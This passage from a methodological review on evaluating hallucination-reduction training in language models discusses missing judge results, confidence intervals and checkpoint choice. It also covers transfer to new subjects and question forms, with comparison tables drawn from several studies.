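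The losses are unlikely to be random, because longer answers need more Gemini calls and so have more chances to fail. Gemini extracts the claims from an answer in one call and then checks them in batches of ten, each batch twice. An answer with 40 claims therefore needs nine calls, and one with 100 claims needs 21. If each call has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently, the shorter answer has an 8.6 per cent chance of dropping out and the longer one a 19.0 per cent chance. Answers with many flagged claims are at even greater risk, because Gemini also has to grade the interventions.

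If the same prompts drop out for both models, the result describes a slightly easier set of prompts. If they drop out for only one model, the problem is worse, because the comparison is biased. Suppose training changed nothing, and both models average 17.5 hallucinations per answer. If the 5 per cent of prompts with the worst answers average 35 hallucinations, and they drop out only for the trained model, its average falls to 16.6, which would look like a 5 per cent reduction.

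The best remedy is to repeat the failed calls until they work. In *Features as Rewards* this should have been possible, because Gemini compared the two models' answers to all 999 prompts in a separate test of quality, so the answers existed. If some calls never succeed, three checks show whether the missing prompts matter:

- Recalculate the reduction using only prompts that are complete for both models.
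- Compare the missing prompts with the others on things known without the judge, such as the subject, the length of the answers and the number of claims the probe flags.
- Fill in pessimistic values for the missing prompts and see whether the conclusion survives.

For the last check, suppose 909 of 999 prompts are complete and show a 10 per cent reduction, and the base model averages as many hallucinations per prompt on the other 90. If the trained model did not improve on those 90, the overall reduction would be 9.1 per cent. If it produced 50 per cent more hallucinations on them than the base model, the overall reduction would still be 4.6 per cent. A team could then report that the missing prompts might shrink the improvement but would be unlikely to erase it.

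Some evaluations can count a failure as a wrong answer, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* does for answers that its software could not read. In a side experiment, one of the paper's confidence measures worked on only 39 of 50 questions. The paper reports that number beside the score and warns that the 39 are "a favourable subset".

### Writing up the result

For comparisons between models, Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation helps other teams work out how many prompts they need. A file with both models' counts for every prompt is even better, because readers can then compute the interval themselves, regroup the prompts by subject or test the effect of exclusions.

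The write-up should also give the rule for choosing the checkpoint, because picking the one that scores best on the test prompts could exaggerate the improvement. Prasad and colleagues evaluated nine checkpoints on the test prompts and used the last, which was not the best on this measure. With seeds 42 and 84, the model's own answers averaged 15.60 and 15.41 hallucinations after 300 steps, compared with 15.65 and 15.81 after 360. The choice of checkpoint is therefore unlikely to have inflated the 10 per cent figure, but readers have to work this out from an appendix.

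For an invented study of about the same size, the main result could read:

> Across 988 of the 1,000 held-out prompts, the trained model made 10 per cent fewer hallucinations per answer than the base model (95 per cent interval over prompts: 7 to 13 per cent). This result is for one training run and one judge.

These details should accompany it:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 per cent, from 17.5 to 15.8 hallucinations per answer |
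| Interval and level | 7 to 13 per cent, at the 95 per cent level |
| Unit redrawn | Whole prompts, within each of four domains |
| Prompts | 1,000 held out, each on a different subject |
| Answers | One from each model to each prompt |
| Training runs | One |
| Pairing | Both models' counts for a prompt always drawn together |
| Exclusions | 12 prompts that the judge could not grade; 9.9 per cent reduction if the model did not improve on them |
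| Judge | Name, version and search tool, with error rates for each model's answers |
| Checkpoint | Lowest hallucination rate on 500 development prompts, chosen before the final test |

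## Does the reduction carry over to new subjects and new kinds of question?

A random split puts the same subjects and kinds of question in both the training and held-out sets. A model that does well on the held-out set may still hallucinate as much as before about chemistry if it was trained on biographies, or in one-line answers if it was trained on essays.

The test in *Features as Rewards* covers four subjects (biography, medicine, citations and law), all of which also appear in the training data. The form of the question hardly changes between training and test. Prasad and colleagues added the same request for specific details to every training and validation prompt. They do not mention this request when they describe how they generated the test answers, but the base model wrote 63.6 claims per test answer and 64.7 per answer in the training and validation data, so the test prompts very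 probably included it too. The 10 per cent reduction in the model's own answers is therefore evidence about familiar subjects and a familiar form of question.

### An interval for each subject

Even for familiar subjects, one overall figure can hide large differences between domains. Reductions of 20, 16, 4 and 0 per cent in four domains average 10 per cent if the base model hallucinates equally often in each. Someone who wants to use the model for legal questions needs the figure for law, with its own interval.

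That interval will be wide. If the paired residuals have a standard deviation of 8 and the base model averages 17.5 hallucinations per answer, as assumed earlier, 250 prompts give a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, twice the margin for all 999. Errors in two domains are independent because the prompts are different, so the margin for the difference between their reductions is $\sqrt{5.7^2 + 5.7^2}$, or about 8 points. A reduction of 12 per cent in medicine and 6 per cent in law would therefore be little evidence that the training works better for medicine.

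Using several intervals also raises the probability that at least one misses the true value. With four independent 95 per cent intervals, that probability is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19 per cent. Using 98.75 per cent intervals lowers it to 5 per cent but increases the margin from 5.7 points to 7.2. A team that wants to single out the domain where its method failed should use the wider intervals.

### Harder tests

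To test whether a reduction carries over to a new subject, a team can leave that subject out of training. For law, it would train one model without the 926 law prompts and another without 926 prompts chosen at random from all subjects, so that both train on the same amount of data. Both models and the base model would answer the same law prompts. If the reduction is 12 per cent with law in training and 9 per cent without it, three quarters of the benefit carries over. The team would repeat this for each subject.

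To support a claim that the reduction carries over to a subject nobody has labelled, both the model's and the probe's training data need to exclude that subject. If only the model's training data excludes law, for example, the probe has still learned from the judge's verdicts on legal claims.

Repeated training is expensive, though less so with probes. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 steps, so four runs that each leave out one subject, plus four controls, would cost about $30,000 for rewards alone. Four subjects would still be too few to show how much the reduction varies across subjects. LongFact covers 38, so a team could leave out several at a time and then bootstrap by resampling whole subjects.

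Changing the form of the question tests whether a model has learned to be careful only when a prompt asks for a long, detailed answer. The cleanest test keeps the facts the same, for example by asking for an account of Ada Lovelace's life and, separately, for the year of her birth. Dropping the request for specific details is an even smaller change, and it makes the prompts more like what people type.

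A benchmark that other researchers built guards against habits the team doesn't know it has, such as reusing a favourite template or preferring famous subjects. The team still needs to check it for overlap with the training data. For example, LongFact++ includes some of Min and colleagues' biographies, so those biographies are not an outside test for a model trained on it.

The model cannot have memorised facts about subjects newer than the base model's original training data, such as a court case decided last month. Nearly every specific detail it gives about them will be a guess, so these prompts mainly test whether it can detect that it lacks the facts. A reduction on them would not show that the model makes better use of the facts it has learned. The judge also needs a search tool that finds recent pages, or it will mark true claims as unsupported.

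### Prompts from other sources

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used outside benchmarks for all its hallucination tests. Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They kept only prompts whose answers contained checkable facts. For long answers, they tested on Min and colleagues' biographies and on WildHallucination, which asks about people, places, computing and other subjects, many of them obscure. For short answers, they used PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

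The relative reductions below come from their published hallucination rates. The table compares their all-or-nothing reward with the VeriScore reward and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, here the more factual one.

| Model and method | Biographies | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing | 40% | 39% | 62% | 43% |
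| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 32% | 38% | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 12% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 43% | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 25% | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 10% | 13% | 0% | 1% |

For long answers, the all-or-nothing reward reduces the hallucination rate by almost the same proportion on biographies and WildHallucination, although the larger model's starting rates were 76 and 48 per cent respectively. This is good evidence that the improvement is not confined to the training prompts. However, WildHallucination's subjects may overlap with those of the training prompts, since both draw on what people ask chatbots about. Chen and colleagues do not report hallucination rates on held-out WildChat prompts, so we cannot tell whether the reduction is smaller on prompts from other sources.

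Another study allows that comparison, and its result is much less encouraging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) modified DPO to make seven open-weight models more factual. They started from Skywork, a collection of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, they swapped the two. They also gave extra weight in training to pairs in which only one answer was factual.

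GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. Chaduvula and colleagues counted any answer below 5 as hallucinated, so their hallucination rates are shares of answers, not of individual claims. They tested on held-out Skywork prompts and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests that other researchers compiled.

| Model | Held-out Skywork prompts, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after |
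|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% → 0.8% | 0.9% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% → 8.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% → 15.4% | 2.0% → 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% → 30.0% | 11.0% → 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% → 6.8% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% → 11.6% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| Average | 22.0% → 11.6% | 3.5% → 3.1% |

The average hallucination rate fell by 47 per cent on the held-out Skywork prompts but by only 10 per cent on AlpacaEval, where three of the seven models hallucinated more after training. On AlpacaEval the method did better than standard DPO for six of the seven models, so Chaduvula and colleagues' claim that it "consistently reduces hallucination" there is nearly true relative to DPO, but not relative to the models before training.

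The starting rates on AlpacaEval were so low that the results don't prove the reduction fails to carry over. The rise for Qwen3-8B is about ten answers out of 805. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, none of the seven changes is clearly distinguishable from zero. A benchmark on which the base model rarely fails can reveal serious damage but has little power to show an improvement.

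It is also not entirely clear what improved on the Skywork prompts. In one published example, the prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and a 9 to a refusal. Part of the drop on Skywork may therefore reflect better refusals of harmful requests. Before training, Qwen3-8B also scored only 4.8 out of 10 for helpfulness on the Skywork prompts, compared with 8.2 on AlpacaEval, so many of its early failures may have been poor answers in general. Fixing either problem would bring little improvement on ordinary requests.

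GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the tests, so a second judge would help here too. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8, but they did not give separate figures for answers before and after training.

### Short questions and refusals

Chen and colleagues found that a reduction on long answers did not guarantee one on short answers. With the VeriScore reward, the smaller Qwen3 model hallucinated 25 to 35 per cent less on long answers but only 7 to 11 per cent less on short ones. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the larger model for general quality, its average hallucination rate rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent on long answers and fell from 60.6 to 58.4 per cent on short ones.

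The all-or-nothing reward did well on short questions, but a short answer is usually one claim, so the model can do little to avoid an error except refuse. The larger model refused selectively on GPQA, as on PopQA. After training, it declined 27.5 per cent of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 50 to 28 per cent of all questions, while correct answers fell from about 49 to 44 per cent.

The abstract reports 44.4 and 21.7 per cent fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62 and 43 per cent, as shown in the table. Chen and colleagues give no intervals, but all their PopQA rates are multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests that they used 500 questions. With that many, the interval for the 62 per cent reduction would run from about 56 to 68 per cent, even without accounting for the pairing of answers by question,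 so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The wording of the prompt is a more serious limit. In these tests, the prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. When the prompt required a best guess instead, the improvement on PopQA almost disappeared, so the 62 per cent applies only if the prompt allows refusal. Most people's questions neither invite nor forbid refusal, and these two tests do not cover that case.

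Chen and colleagues also used PopQA and GPQA with forced answers as two of their ten tests of other abilities. The rest cover following instructions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The average score barely changed, from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. These tests show whether the training damaged other skills, but a stable programming score is no evidence that a model invents fewer facts about software.

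Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained for refusal directly. They asked a model each question ten times and classed it as known if at least seven answers were right, and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then computed the average difference between the activations for known and unknown questions. Finally, they trained part of one layer to shift the activations for unknown questions further in the direction associated with not knowing, and those for known questions the other way.

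On three sets of short questions, including PopQA, this cut hallucinations by roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Yang and colleagues also report that the refusals carry over to unknown questions from outside the training distribution. Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer, so a model could lower it by refusing more often, without becoming more accurate. Questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten count as neither known nor unknown, although it is hardest to decide whether to answer these. Accuracy on known questions fell from 91 to 85 per cent on PopQA and changed by little more than a percentage point on the other two sets.

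Chaduvula and colleagues tested one of their models, Qwen2.5-14B, on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In the main multiple-choice version, the model's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent. With 500 questions the margin of error is about 6 points, so the improvement is probably real. The benchmark supplies the correct answers, so no language-model judge was involved. But in this version the model only assigns probabilities to the listed options and does not write anything. The result suggests that the model got better at choosing between given statements, which is quite different from inventing fewer details in an essay.

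### Detectors on new subjects

Studies of hallucination detectors often include tests on new subjects, but their results are not evidence about training a model to hallucinate less. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared ways of telling true claims from false ones in answers by Llama-3-8B. They labelled the claims with the help of Google Search, trained detectors on LongFact, and tested them on biographies. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

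| Detector | Trained and tested on biographies | Trained on LongFact, tested on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tuned copy of the model | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| Asking the model "true or false?", no training | 72.3% | 72.3% |

On the new subject, the probe lost 5.9 points and did slightly worse than asking the model whether each claim was true. The fine-tuned detector kept a small lead. These differences are uncertain because Qin and colleagues give no confidence intervals and their LongFact test contained only a few hundred claims. If the biography test was about as large, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points.

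Some of the probe's drop may also come from how the data were split. Qin and colleagues describe dividing the labelled claims into training, validation and test sets, apparently without keeping claims from the same answer together. A detector trained and tested on biographies may therefore have been trained on other claims about the same person, which would inflate the 77.0. The threshold could also contribute to the drop, since a cut-off that suits LongFact may be too strict or too lenient for biographies even if the probe still ranks the claims well.

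Transfer between forms of question can also be stronger in one direction. The probes that Obeso and colleagues tested carried over much better from long answers to trivia than the other way round, which is a reason to label long answers when fitting a probe.

None of these results shows that a trained model hallucinates less on new subjects. Suppose a probe works equally well on biographies and law, and is used to train a model on biographies alone. The probe will find false claims in the model's legal answers, but there may be as many as before, because the training may have changed only how the model writes about people. Conversely, a model might learn from biographies to leave out details it is unsure of, and do the same in legal answers, even if the probe is useless on law. The only way to find out is to have a judge grade legal answers from both the base model and the trained model.

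Whether a detector transfers to new subjects matters directly when it runs alongside the model, as it does for most of the 58 per cent reduction in *Features as Rewards*. In one of those runs, repairs outnumbered damaged true claims by about 2.1 per answer. On a new subject, the probes might catch only 3.5 hallucinations per answer. If the model still repaired 59 per cent of them and false alarms damaged 2 true claims per answer, the net gain would be $3.5 \times 0.59 - 2$, or almost zero. Even a detector that transfers perfectly would preserve only the part of the reduction that depends on detection. Qin and colleagues studied only detection, and suggest training a model on a detector's feedback as a possible next step.

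### Comparing the tests

The table lists tests of trained models separately from the test of a detector. "Interval" refers to uncertainty from the choice of test prompts or questions unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Study | What was new in the test | Judge | Interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Prompts, on four subjects also used in training | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also labelled the training data | None; results for three seeds | A reduction on familiar subjects in a familiar form |
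| Chen and colleagues, long answers | Two prompt sets from other sources | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, not used for the reward | None | A reduction on long answers beyond the training source |
| Chen and colleagues, short answers | PopQA and GPQA | GPT-4.1 for PopQA, exact matching for GPQA | None | Selective refusal when the prompt allows it |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, AlpacaEval | General requests from another source | GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the training data | None | No clear change from the models before training |
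| Chaduvula and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Multiple-choice questions on misconceptions | Reference answers | None | Better choices between listed answers, for one model |
| Yang and colleagues | Unknown questions from outside the training distribution | Reference answers decide which questions are unknown | ± figures for refusals and accuracy on known questions, source of variation unclear | Refusal of short questions the model cannot answer |
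| Qin and colleagues | Biography claims, for a detector trained on LongFact | Llama-3-8B with Google Search | None | Partial transfer of detection, with no test of reduction |
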